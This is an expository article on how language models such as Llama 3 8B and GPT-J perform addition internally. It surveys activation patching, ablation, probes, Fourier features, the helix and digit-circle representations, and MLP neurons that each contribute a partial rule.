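# How language models do arithmetic with many small contributions

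## How a model answers an addition prompt, and how its parts are tested

Large language models can correctly complete a short sum such as "36+59=" without a calculator or written working. They learned to do this during training, which adjusted billions of numerical weights until the models predicted text well, and not from an addition routine written by a programmer. The procedure for adding is somewhere in those weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, often use addition as a test case because the correct answer is always known and they can run every pair of small numbers through a model and look at what happens inside.

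Many small units each make some answers a little more likely and others a little less likely, and no single component computes the sum. The model answers 95 rather than 94 or 85 because the units' combined effect favours 95. Researchers can identify many of these units. It is harder to determine whether the whole collection follows a rule short enough to write down, and stating that question properly takes some background.

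### From prompt to answer

Many of the experiments use Llama 3 8B, a model with eight billion weights that Meta released in 2024, or its close successor Llama 3.1 8B. Both are small and old by current standards, but their weights are public, and researchers need access to a model's weights to switch off a single neuron.

The model first splits the text into tokens, the units it works with. "36+59=" becomes four of them: "36", "+", "59" and "=". Each token gets a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers, and the vectors then pass through 32 layers. A layer holds an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, which the literature calls an MLP (for multilayer perceptron). Neither block overwrites what is already there. Each adds its output to the vector at that token position, and this running total is the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse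 in the Neuron Basis*, write it as

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the attention output of layer $i$ and $m^{(i)}$ the MLP output.

MLPs work on one position at a time. Only attention moves information between positions. As Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain in *PatchLens*, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the residual stream at "36" never contains anything about 59. The model predicts what follows "=" from the residual stream at "=", so attention has to move information about both numbers there.

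Moving information to the last position takes surprisingly few attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that six heads in the whole of Llama 3 8B are enough for addition. Three of them serve all four arithmetic operations: one in layer 2 copies from the operator, one in layer 15 from the second number, and one in layer 16 from the first. Performance did not suffer when the researchers stopped those three positions from receiving any information from other positions before the heads copied from them. So information about 36, "+" and 59 arrives separately at "=", the last position, where the MLPs then combine it.

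After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at "=" by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If "95" has the highest logit, it is the most likely output. Each run of the network produces one token. To generate more text, the software appends that token to the prompt and runs the network again.

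The experiments study that single run. A chatbot may instead write out the carrying step by step, which takes many runs, or pass the problem to a calculator. We can infer little about either method from a finding about a single run.

### One token per number, or one per digit

Treating "36" as one token is a design choice. Google's PaLM, the early Llama models and the Qwen models split every number into single digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), while newer Llama versions and OpenAI's recent open models have a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits. Llama 3 thus has a thousand number tokens, from 0 to 999, and its vocabulary does not show that "95" and "94" share a digit.

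The tokeniser still splits longer numbers into pieces. *IGC* (2025), which describes a calculator module for Llama 3.1 8B, reports that the tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left. 12345 therefore becomes "123" and "45", and the units digit of a long number can be the first, second or third digit of the last token. *Tokenization counts* (2024), by Singh and Strouse, used commas to force grouping from the right, and accuracy on the test sums rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. Those models are long out of date, and even then the gap narrowed as models got larger.

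Llama 3 therefore has to compute all of "95" in one run, including the carry. A single-digit model outputs "9" in one run and "5" in the next. Its first run still has to account for the carry, because the tens digits of 36 and 59 add up to 8 and the carry from 6+9 makes that 9. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of model on three-digit additions without carries. Llama 3 8B got 100% right, and Gemma 2 9B, a single-digit model, got 98.5%.

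### The output of an MLP is a sum over neurons

An MLP in Llama 3 8B has about 14,000 hidden units, or neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the residual stream, and then adds to the residual stream a fixed vector multiplied by that number. Training sets the vector once and for all; only the multiplier changes from prompt to prompt. With $h$ for the layer's input, $a_i(h)$ for the activation of neuron $i$ and $v_i$ for its output vector,

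$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i a_i(h)\, v_i$$

leaving out constant bias terms. (Llama multiplies two quantities to get each activation, where older models compute one. The equation is the same for both designs.)

Now take the logit of a candidate answer $w$. It is the dot product of the final residual stream with that answer's unembedding vector $u_w$. The residual stream is itself a sum, so the dot product splits into one term per contributor, and the term that belongs to neuron $i$ is

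$$a_i(h)\,(u_w \cdot v_i)$$

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, worked this out for language models in general. The dot product in brackets depends only on the weights, so every neuron has a fixed profile of scores over the answers from 0 to 999, and the prompt just scales that profile up or down.

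Suppose a neuron has activation 2 on "36+59=", and its output vector has dot product 0.1 with the vector for "95". The neuron then adds 0.2 to the logit of "95". If its dot products with the vectors for "85" and "75" are also 0.1, it adds 0.2 to their logits too, and any difference between the three logits must come from other neurons. The literature calls neurons with a recognisable pattern of this sort heuristic neurons.

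Before unembedding, the model rescales the final vector by a factor that depends on the whole vector, so the terms add up exactly only if that factor is held fixed for the prompt. Each term also covers only a neuron's direct effect. A neuron in layer 17 also changes the input of every later layer, and Nikankin and colleagues found neurons whose output vectors seem to encode facts about one operand for later neurons instead of promoting answers.

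The components' contributions are summed in logits, so the effect of each on a token's odds doesn't depend on the others. Adding 2 to a token's logit always multiplies its odds by about 7.4, but the change in probability depends on the starting point. It might raise an answer from 0.1% to 0.7%, or from 27% to 73%. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend measuring differences between logits, and they warn especially against pass-or-fail measures such as accuracy. When many components contribute, such measures make the one that happens to lift the right answer past the threshold look decisive, while the others seem to have no effect.

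### Changing parts and decoding them

The sum over neurons gives each neuron's direct contribution, but finding which components the answer depends on requires an intervention. In the standard method, activation patching, researchers run the model on "21+17=" and save its activations. They then run it on "36+59=", replace one component's activation with the saved one, and check whether "95" becomes less likely and "38" more likely. Nikankin and colleagues patched each attention head and MLP at each position this way, using random pairs of prompts, and later patched single neurons.

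If the output changes, the component carries something that differs between the two prompts and affects the answer. A component can still be active when the output stays the same. Both prompts here contain a plus sign, for instance, so a component that only handles the operator would not show up. Similarly, if either of two heads can do a job, corrupting one of them changes nothing, though copying a good activation into a corrupted run does reveal it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which other components compensated for about 70% of the loss when one was disrupted. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that patching one activation at a time may miss behaviour that depends on many activations jointly, and recommends combining it with ablation.

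Ablation removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets the component's activation to zero. This is simple, but zero may not be a typical value, so it can put the network in a state it never reaches in normal use. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over many prompts, which removes information that varies between sums but keeps what is constant, such as the fact that a number should come next. If the model adds less accurately after either kind of ablation, it relied on the component in that setting, but the result doesn't show what the component computes.

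Researchers also use ablation in reverse, to test whether a proposed set of components (a circuit) is enough. They ablate everything outside the circuit $C$ and compute its faithfulness,

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is some score of performance, $M$ the intact model and $\varnothing$ the model with every component ablated. A value of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model. Nikankin and colleagues report 0.96 on average over the four operations, and 0.97 for addition with the six heads. That circuit, however, includes every MLP in full, so the figure says that most attention heads are dispensable and nothing about neurons. A separate test showed that about 200 neurons per layer, some 1.5%, are enough in the middle and late layers.

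High faithfulness shows that a circuit is sufficient under one kind of ablation, but not that it is the smallest possible circuit or that anyone understands it. The choice of score also matters. Nikankin and colleagues divide the correct answer's logit by the highest logit, so a model with a logit of 19 for the right answer and 20 for its neighbour would have a ratio of 0.95 but give the wrong sum. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-tested published circuits for other tasks and found that small changes in the ablation procedure changed the scores considerably.

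Other methods decode activations without changing them. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some quantity, here the answer, from the residual stream. In Llama 3 8B, such probes could recover the answer only at the "=" position and only from layer 16 onwards, which is consistent with the operands arriving there and MLPs combining them. A successful probe shows that a linear rule can extract the information, but the model may not use it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) note this risk in *Arithmetic in the Wild* before testing their own probes by intervention.

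The logit lens applies the model's own unembedding matrix, without any training, to a vector from an earlier layer and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Applied to a neuron's output vector, it gives the fixed profile of scores described above. It shows which tokens a vector already points towards, but *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) stresses that this is no evidence that later layers use the information. The lens can also mislead because it systematically favours some tokens over others until the very end of the network, as *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found.

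### Learned units in place of neurons

Because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things and one concept may be spread over many neurons, many researchers train a second network to find better units than neurons. A sparse autoencoder takes a vector from inside the model and reconstructs it as a weighted sum of learned directions, with all but a few of the weights constrained to zero. A transcoder works similarly, but it takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, so it approximates the computation rather than just reconstructing a vector. The learned directions in both are called dictionary features.

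Both are approximations that always leave some error. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, also object that a transcoder has a different functional form from the network it imitates, which makes its description of the computation hard to relate to the network's weights. Plain neurons are not clearly a worse choice. On a test of subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues found neuron circuits as small as those built from autoencoder features, with about 200 neurons giving nearly perfect faithfulness. They concede, however, that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

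### Counting units is not measuring a description

A computation can be distributed without being complicated. Knowing how many units take part in an addition, how much each contributes, or how long a full description must be is not enough to determine the other two.

The number of neurons counted as taking part in addition depends heavily on the test used. Baeumel and colleagues selected neurons in Llama 3 8B whose activations distinguish one digit sum from another, which included about 60% of the MLP neurons per layer. Nikankin and colleagues ranked neurons by the effect of patching and needed 200 per layer. Feucht and colleagues looked in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B for neurons that write into the directions carrying the sum, and found 28, or 0.2% of the layer. These figures are compatible because far more neurons carry some information about the digits than have much effect on the answer.

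The size of each contribution is a separate property. A thousand neurons that each add 0.01 to a logit have the same total effect as ten neurons that each add 1, but the effect of removing one neuron from the first group would be too small to detect in nearly any experiment. The 28 neurons from layer 18 are closer to the second case, at least as a group. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other neurons in that layer left it at 86%.

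Neither figure determines how long a description of the circuit must be. Imagine 1,000 neurons, numbered from 1, where neuron $k$ adds 0.01 to the logit of every answer of $k$ or more. The answer $n$ then receives $0.01n$ in total. This short formula describes the combined effect of all thousand neurons, even though each contributes little. Now imagine 20 neurons that each add irregular amounts to the logits of the thousand possible answers. This circuit is far smaller, but unless those amounts follow some pattern, describing it takes 20,000 numbers.

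*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives a real example of the first kind of case. It studies a small network trained on addition that wraps around like a clock, and replaces the sum over the network's neurons with an integral that has a closed formula. It also bounds the formula's error without running the network on every input.

Several researchers have proposed judging explanations in general by their description length. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) defines a network's mechanisms as the components that give the shortest total description of its behaviour, and *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) treats a shorter description as a measurable improvement in an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the full record of a network's computation on any input is a valid explanation, though a hopelessly complex one. Accuracy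 has to count too, because the explanation "it adds the numbers" is very short but predicts none of the model's mistakes.

The many contributions to addition in a pretrained model may turn out to be pieces of one scheme, such as adding angles on a few circles that represent the numbers (the pairs of directions that encode these circles are called Fourier features). If so, a short description of the scheme would predict the logits, the errors, and how removing a given neuron would affect sums nobody has tried yet. The other possibility is that the neurons' rules overlap and misfire in ways that no general description captures, so the shortest accurate description is about as long as the list of neurons.

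## How numbers are represented: circles, digits and a line

A model can add angles only if it already represents each number as a set of angles. Those angles would have to be in the residual stream at the number's own position, such as "36", before attention moves anything to "=". Different studies have found circles there, a separate circle for each decimal digit, and a line along which numbers increase. These descriptions overlap considerably, and much of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies looked at different numbers.

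### Peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10

Every number token has an embedding, the vector that enters the first layer. The first coordinate of the embeddings for 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 999 is a sequence of a thousand values, and so is every other coordinate. A Fourier transform rewrites such a sequence as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each. With $e(n)$ for the vector of the number $n$ and $N$ for how many numbers there are,

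$$F_\nu = N^{-1/2}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} \left(\cos 2\pi\nu n - i\,\sin 2\pi\nu n\right) e(n)$$

where $\nu$ is the frequency in cycles per step from one number to the next, so that the period is $T = 1/\nu$. The squared length $\|F_\nu\|^2$ is the strength of that wave over all coordinates together. If the vectors had nothing to do with numerical order, all frequencies would be about equally strong.

Some frequencies are much stronger than others. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found strong components with periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of many pretrained models. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found that eight models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families have the same 63 strongest frequencies. They saw no such agreement for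 random sets of other tokens.

These periods come from decimal notation. The last digit repeats every ten numbers, so anything that depends only on the last digit has period 10. A Fourier transform splits any such pattern into waves that complete one, two, three, four or five cycles in ten numbers, with periods of 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2. The period-2 wave separates odd from even, and the period-5 wave has the same value at 2 and at 7. Much in text depends on the last digit. Round numbers such as 50 are more common than 51 or 53. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same peaks in a count of how often each number token occurs, with no model involved.

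Fu and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on six-digit addition in different bases. In base 10, the remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10 became easy to read from the embeddings. In base 15, the remainders for 3, 5 and 15 were readable. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies and no remainder was readable. They argue that a model can work out the last digit from two smaller remainders in bases 10 and 15, because 10 and 15 split into factors with no common divisor, while 16 does not. This doesn't fully explain the base-16 result, since the last digit in base 16 still determines whether a number is even.

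A spectrum gives only a rough indication of the periods, though. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) analysed 360 numbers in GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with six billion weights, and found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. With 361 numbers, the peak at period 2 disappeared, because a whole number of two-step cycles fits into 360 but not into 361. They used the spectrum to choose which periods to try, then tested those periods separately.

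### The helix

The spectrum was not the only regularity they found. The direction along which the vectors for 0 to 99 vary most is close to a straight line in the number itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore modelled the residual stream at a number $a$ as one linear term plus four circles:

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^{\top}, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]$$

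with periods $T = 2, 5, 10, 100$. They added the period of 100 because that wave is strong and because our number system is decimal. $B(a)$ is a list of nine values that depends only on the number. $C$ is a matrix with 4,096 rows and nine columns, the same for every number, and each column is the direction in the residual stream that carries one of the nine values. With a single period the points would wind around a line as they advance along it, like a spring, hence the name helix.

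For the number 17, the linear term is 17. Its remainders give its positions on the circles. The table compares these positions with those of 18 and 27.

| Period | Remainder of 17 | Angle of 17 | Angle of 18 | Angle of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 180° | 0° | 180° |
| 5 | 2 | 144° | 216° | 144° |
| 10 | 7 | 252° | 288° | 252° |
| 100 | 17 | 61.2° | 64.8° | 97.2° |

On the period-100 circle, 17 and 18 nearly coincide. If every circle had radius 1, they would be 0.06 apart there, and a little noise would be enough to confuse them. The distance is 0.62 on the period-10 circle, 1.18 on the period-5 circle and 2 at period 2, where they sit at opposite ends. The small circles cannot distinguish 17 from 27 at all, but on the large one these are 36° apart. So the large circle places the number roughly and the small ones settle its last digit. In GPT-J the radii are unequal and tend to grow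 with the period, which makes up for some of the crowding on the large circle. (The period-2 "circle" is really just two points, because its sine is zero at every whole number. The nine functions are in effect eight.)

In a preliminary experiment, Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether a precise line is enough for addition. They fitted a straight line to GPT-J's vectors for 0 to 99, and the fit was excellent, with an $R^2$ of 0.997. They then added numbers by adding their positions on the line and taking the nearest number as the answer. For sums up to 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

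### Fitting the helix and patching it in

To find $C$, they collected the residual stream at the first operand for each number from 0 to 99. They reduced these vectors to 100 dimensions by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They then used linear regression to find the 100-by-9 matrix that best predicts the reduced vectors from $B(a)$, and reversed the PCA step to turn this matrix into $C$. They did this at every layer and for every combination of one to four periods.

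The researchers patched the fitted vectors into the model to test whether it uses what the formula captures. For example, when GPT-J runs on "82+59=", they replace the residual stream at "82" with the helix formula's vector for 36 and measure how much the logit of "95" (36+59) rises. They averaged this increase over 100 pairs of prompts that GPT-J answers correctly.

The table compares the helix with several alternatives by how much patching in each one raises the correct answer's logit at the best layer, on addition and five other tasks. Patching in the real vector for 36 gives the full effect. The PCA version keeps only the nine strongest principal components of the real vector. The circle version drops the helix's linear term, and the polynomial version replaces the waves with powers of $a$ up to $a^9$.

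| Task | Real vector | Helix | PCA | Polynomial | Circles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 | 6.83 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 | 6.52 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.25 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 | 4.85 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.12 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 | 4.34 |

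For addition, the helix restores 86% of the effect of the real vector. PCA is a demanding comparison because it keeps part of the actual activation and, by construction, as much of the variation between numbers as nine directions can hold. The helix replaces the activation with a formula and still does better, so some of the largest differences between number vectors must matter little for addition.

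Removing the linear term worsens the result by only 0.38. This probably understates the role of a number's size, because each number from 0 to 99 also has a distinct position on the period-100 circle, and the direction representing that circle's sine overlaps with the direction of the line.

Several controls make it unlikely that the helix fits only because its nine functions are flexible enough to fit anything. When Kantamneni and Tegmark randomly reassigned the numbers to the vectors and fitted a helix, patching it in had no useful effect. When they fitted the helix on 80% of the numbers and patched in the other 20%, it still worked better than PCA. They also fitted a period-100 helix to all numbers that do not end in 3, then projected 3, 13, 23 and so on into it. These numbers fell in about the right places, with 93 between 89 and 95. Removing the helix's directions from the residual stream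 harmed addition about as much as removing the whole vector. The patching results were similar for the second operand, and for the operands in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

On the other tasks, the helix beats PCA for subtraction and for parity, where the effects are tiny, but it does worse than PCA for integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and the simple equation. The equation is the most informative of these, because solving $x - a = 0$ only requires copying $a$, and GPT-J gets about 96% of such prompts right, yet the helix restores only 68% of the effect. The vector at the operand must contain something else that the model uses for copying, perhaps which token it is. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore claim that the model uses the helix for addition and leave open what it uses for the other tasks.

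The helix results cover only two-digit operands. In GPT-J, the main direction of variation has a sharp break at 100, so three-digit numbers appear to have a separate representation. Using four periods is also a simplification. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for every period from 1 to 150 on sums in Llama 3.1 8B and could reliably recover 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. When they set the angles on these circles to those of another number, the output moved towards that number, but only after they had enlarged the circles tenfold. The probes read the sum at "=", not the operands, but the results suggest that a complete formula would have more than four circles.

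### A circle for each digit

The period-10 circle gives a number's last digit. Levy and Geva proposed in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) that each of the other digits also has a circle. They had noticed that wrong answers on long sums usually differ from the right one in a single digit, which would be odd if a model represented numbers as quantities.

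For each digit position they trained a circular probe, a matrix $P$ with two rows that turns an activation $h$ into a point in a plane. Training minimises

$$\left\|\,P h - \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi d}{10},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi d}{10}\right)\right\|^2$$

where $d$ is the digit, and the angle of the resulting point then gives the probe's reading. They trained on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested on the other 200. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, the probes got every digit right for 91% of the numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Mistral splits numbers into single digits and Llama does not, so the tokeniser alone does not explain the result. The same recipe in other bases mostly stayed below 20%, with base 5 a partial exception. One large circle for the whole value, on which neighbouring numbers are only 0.18° apart, gave the right number less than 1% of the time.

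To test whether Llama 3 8B uses these circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375+0=" and rotated one digit's representation half a turn around its circle at layer 3. On a circle of ten, this adds 5 to the digit, so rotating the tens digit should change 375 to 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 15% of cases for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units. About half of the outputs came close, typically with the digit off by one. When they instead shifted the activation along a linear direction for the number's value, the model gave the intended number less than 1% of the time.

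The circles evidently affect the output, but most attempts failed. This was despite the researchers scaling the reversed components up by a factor of 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may also hold the same number in other forms, or that some information has already moved elsewhere before layer 3.

For two-digit numbers, their account is hard to tell apart from the helix. The tens digit of 17 is 1, which puts it at 36° on a tens-digit circle, while its angle on the period-100 circle is 61.2°. The difference of 25.2° is a tenth of its angle on the units circle. Across all two-digit numbers, the period-100 angle is between 0° and 32.4° ahead of the tens-digit angle. Without noise, a probe that turns the period-100 circle back by 16.2° and rounds to the nearest tenth of a turn gets every tens digit right. We should therefore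 expect high accuracy on the tens digit under the helix account too. The two accounts differ on whether the angle jumps at each new ten or moves smoothly between tens, and the test with numbers ending in 3 favours smooth movement, at least in GPT-J.

### A direction for size

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) looked for a single direction along which numbers increase. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, they trained linear probes on two Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B, using sums of numbers with two to ten digits. Despite the title, the probes predict the logarithm of the value. The predictions correlated closely with the true values at every layer, but fewer than half were within 1% of the right number, and more flexible probes did no better. A direction like this encodes a number's approximate size but doesn't determine its last digits.

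Adding the probe's direction to layers 14 to 19 of Mistral made the model's answer larger in 73% of tests, well above the baseline. This is only weak evidence that the model uses the direction, because any larger number counted as a success. Another experiment fits the idea that the model represents numbers as digits better than the idea that it places them on a line. On "5678+1234", patching just the second digit of the first number with a 9 changed the answer from 6912 to 7212, as if the prompt had contained 5978. However, Mistral has one token per digit, so it is not very surprising that separate digits have separate effects.

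If the direction follows the logarithm, then 10 and 100 are as far apart as 100 and 1,000. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Number Representations in LLMs* by projecting activations onto their first principal component. In Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, the numbers were almost perfectly in order, with nearly logarithmic spacing. In Llama 3.1 8B the order was poor, with a rank correlation of 0.41. Longer numbers have more tokens in several of these models, so they ran random letter strings of matching length as a control. The letter strings also formed a fairly well-ordered line in Pythia and Mistral, so the number of tokens may account for part of the effect in those two models.

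In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) compared distances between the vectors of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Differences between the numbers' logarithms predicted these distances better than differences between the numbers themselves at all 16 layers of interest in both models. The logarithmic differences explained 55% to 63% of the variation, while the number of digits explained 8% to 15%. Cacioli argues that this reconciles the linear and logarithmic findings, since a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over a short range.

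Cacioli's study does not settle much about the circles. Of the 26 numbers it used, all those from 20 upwards are multiples of ten, which share the same point on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10, so the choice of numbers hides most of the periodic structure. Cacioli had planned to search for periodic structure if the simpler curves fitted badly, but they fitted well enough that the search was never run. The causal results are mixed. In early layers, moving activations along the size direction changed the model's comparisons of quantities about four times as much as moving them in random directions. In later layers, where the logarithmic pattern is clearest, it had hardly more effect than random directions.

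Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) directly compared possible formats in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*. They trained probes on the embeddings of some of the numbers from 0 to 999 and tested whether the probes could identify the rest exactly. Each number has only one embedding, so a probe cannot memorise the test numbers and has to use a pattern that extends to them. Probes built from sine and cosine waves were almost perfect in most models and consistently more accurate than linear, logarithmic and binary ones. In Llama 3 1B, this probe misidentified only 0, 4, 977 and 999. When the researchers moved those four embeddings closer to the general pattern, the model's error rate on additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%.

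The exception was OLMo 2 32B. Its embeddings show little of the wave pattern and the probe did badly on them, yet it got only 0.05% of additions wrong, fewer than most of the other models. A model evidently doesn't need waves in its embeddings to add well, although it could still build them in its early layers.

The accounts are therefore mostly compatible. A direction for size encodes roughly how big the number is, and circles with decimal periods encode its exact value. The size direction is linear over two-digit numbers and compressed over larger ranges. Levy and Geva's probes and the helix differ mainly in the shape they give to the tens. None of these groups has shown that its description is complete.

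### When a peak is not a usable feature

Fu and colleagues found the peaks at 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including large Transformers (the attention-and-MLP design of Llama and GPT-J), language models of other designs, and word embeddings from the 2010s. Since a plain count of tokens has the same peaks, they asked when a peak means that the embeddings contain information a model could use. They counted the information as usable if a linear probe could read $n \bmod T$, the remainder when $n$ is divided by $T$, from the embedding of $n$.

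They proved a theorem about this. Numbers with the same remainder form a class, so there are $T$ classes. The strength of all waves that repeat every $T$ numbers is

$$\Phi_T = \sum_{\ell=1}^{T-1} \left\|F_{\ell/T}\right\|^2$$

which, apart from a factor of $N$, is the variance of the class averages. The first part of the theorem says that if $\Phi_T = 0$, no linear probe can do better than guessing. The second says that for any $T \ge 2$, any $C > 0$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there are embeddings with $\Phi_T > C$ for which no linear classifier is right more often than $1/T + \varepsilon$. Periodic strength is necessary, in short, but no amount of it is sufficient.

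The proof of the first part covers only probes that tell classes apart by their averages. For example, if the even numbers from 0 to 6 have the values −3, 1, 1 and 1, and the odd numbers from 1 to 7 have the values 3, −1, −1 and −1, both averages are zero, so $\Phi_2 = 0$. Yet the rule "positive means even" is right for six of the eight numbers. This does not affect the second part, which the argument depends on.

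The proof of the second part gives each number a single value,

$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod T) + B\,\lfloor n/T \rfloor$$

where $\lfloor n/T \rfloor$ is $n/T$ rounded down. Take $T = 10$, so that $A$ multiplies the last digit and $B$ multiplies the number of complete tens. If $B$ is tiny, all numbers ending in 7 sit close together near $7A$, and a linear classifier can cut the line into ten pieces, one for each last digit. If $B$ is larger than $9A$, each block of ten numbers lies entirely beyond the one before. The last digits along the line then run from 0 to 9 over and over, and ten pieces are far too few to separate them. With 1,000 numbers, no linear classifier can be right more than 10.9% of the time. But $\Phi_{10}$ depends only on $A$ and is the same in both cases.

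$\Phi_T$ measures how strong these waves are, not how far they stand out from their neighbours. In this construction, they barely stand out when $B$ is large. Random noise can cause the same failure even when there is an obvious peak. If each of 1,000 numbers is given its last digit as a value, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 20, the wave with period 10 is on average more than seven times as strong as its neighbours, because the transform pools all the numbers and the errors mostly cancel. But a classifier has to classify each number separately, and the best possible one is right about 12% of the time.

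Real networks can fail in a similar way. Fu and colleagues trained several models of around 300 million weights on the same ten billion tokens of web text, including a Transformer and an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. They scored the probes with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect classification. Probes on the Transformer scored 96 for odd or even and 85 for the last digit. Probes on the LSTM scored about 0 on both, although its $\Phi_{10}$ was larger than the Transformer's. In the LSTM's embeddings, numbers with the same last digit were scattered so widely along the directions that carried the periodic signal that the classes overlapped.

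A shallower LSTM also failed, but giving the LSTM a residual stream like the Transformer's raised the scores to 85 for odd or even and 39 for the last digit.

With the model design held fixed, changing the training text could remove the usable features but leave the peaks. When the researchers replaced every number token with one drawn at random according to the overall frequencies, the Transformer's embeddings still had all the peaks, but the probes did no better than chance. When they used realistic sequences of numbers taken from other documents, so that the numbers no longer matched the surrounding words, the last-digit score dropped from 85 to 29. With the original text, the score was 45 when numbers could not interact with each other and 77 when up to eight could. It also rose with context length, from 41 with two tokens to 72 with 64. A model can get the peaks from token counts alone,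 but it uses how numbers occur with words and with each other to learn to separate the last digits.

A Fourier spectrum alone is therefore poor evidence that a model has a feature it can use, and even weaker evidence that the model uses it. Fu and colleagues direct this criticism at earlier work that inferred modular structure from spectra, including that of Zhou and colleagues. However, Zhou and colleagues also removed frequencies from a fine-tuned GPT-2 and measured how much its performance dropped. The criticism does not apply to the patching results for the helix, which do not depend on the spectrum.

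The features are readable in pretrained language models. Fu and colleagues probed eight models, from GPT-2 with 124 million weights to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, and all scored above 98 for remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10. Llama 3 8B also scored 99.8 for division by 3, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 84 for 7 and 92 for 9, although the helix formula has no periods of 3, 7 or 9. It is doubtful that addition uses these extra features. Feucht and colleagues tried every period up to 150 on the sums in Llama 3.1 8B and could not reliably recover a period of 3.

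## Neurons that each contribute a partial rule

Circles, digits and lines describe a number at its own position in the prompt, but the answer has to appear at "=", after attention has moved information about both operands there. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, used activation patching to find the components that produce the answer. They worked mainly with GPT-J and asked it questions such as "How much is 25 plus 7?" after two solved examples. They patched one attention block or MLP at a time with activations from a question about other numbers. The components with large effects were the first MLP at the operands and, at the last position, attention blocks in layers 11 to 18 and MLPs around layer 20.

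A large effect could mean that a component carries the operands or that it carries the answer. To tell these apart, Stolfo and colleagues chose pairs of questions with the same answer, such as 25+7 and 14+18. Patching between these questions still changes a component that carries the operands, but it doesn't change one that carries only the answer, because both answers are 32. The late MLPs at the last position accounted for 40.2% of the effect of all MLPs, measured on a logarithmic scale, when the answers differed, but only 4.4% when the answers were equal. The attention effects hardly changed. The late MLPs' share also fell steeply in the three other models the researchers tested.

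These MLPs also became more important as a model learned a new skill. Before Pythia 2.8B was fine-tuned on sums with three operands, only the MLP in its last layer had a clear effect at the last position. After fine-tuning, the model got about 40% of such sums right. Earlier MLPs in the second half of the network now had a clear effect too, and the late MLPs' share had risen from 13.5% to 24.7%.

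These results don't explain how the late MLPs get from 25 and 7 to 32. Nikankin and colleagues (ICLR 2025) looked for the answer in individual neurons.

### From whole layers to single neurons

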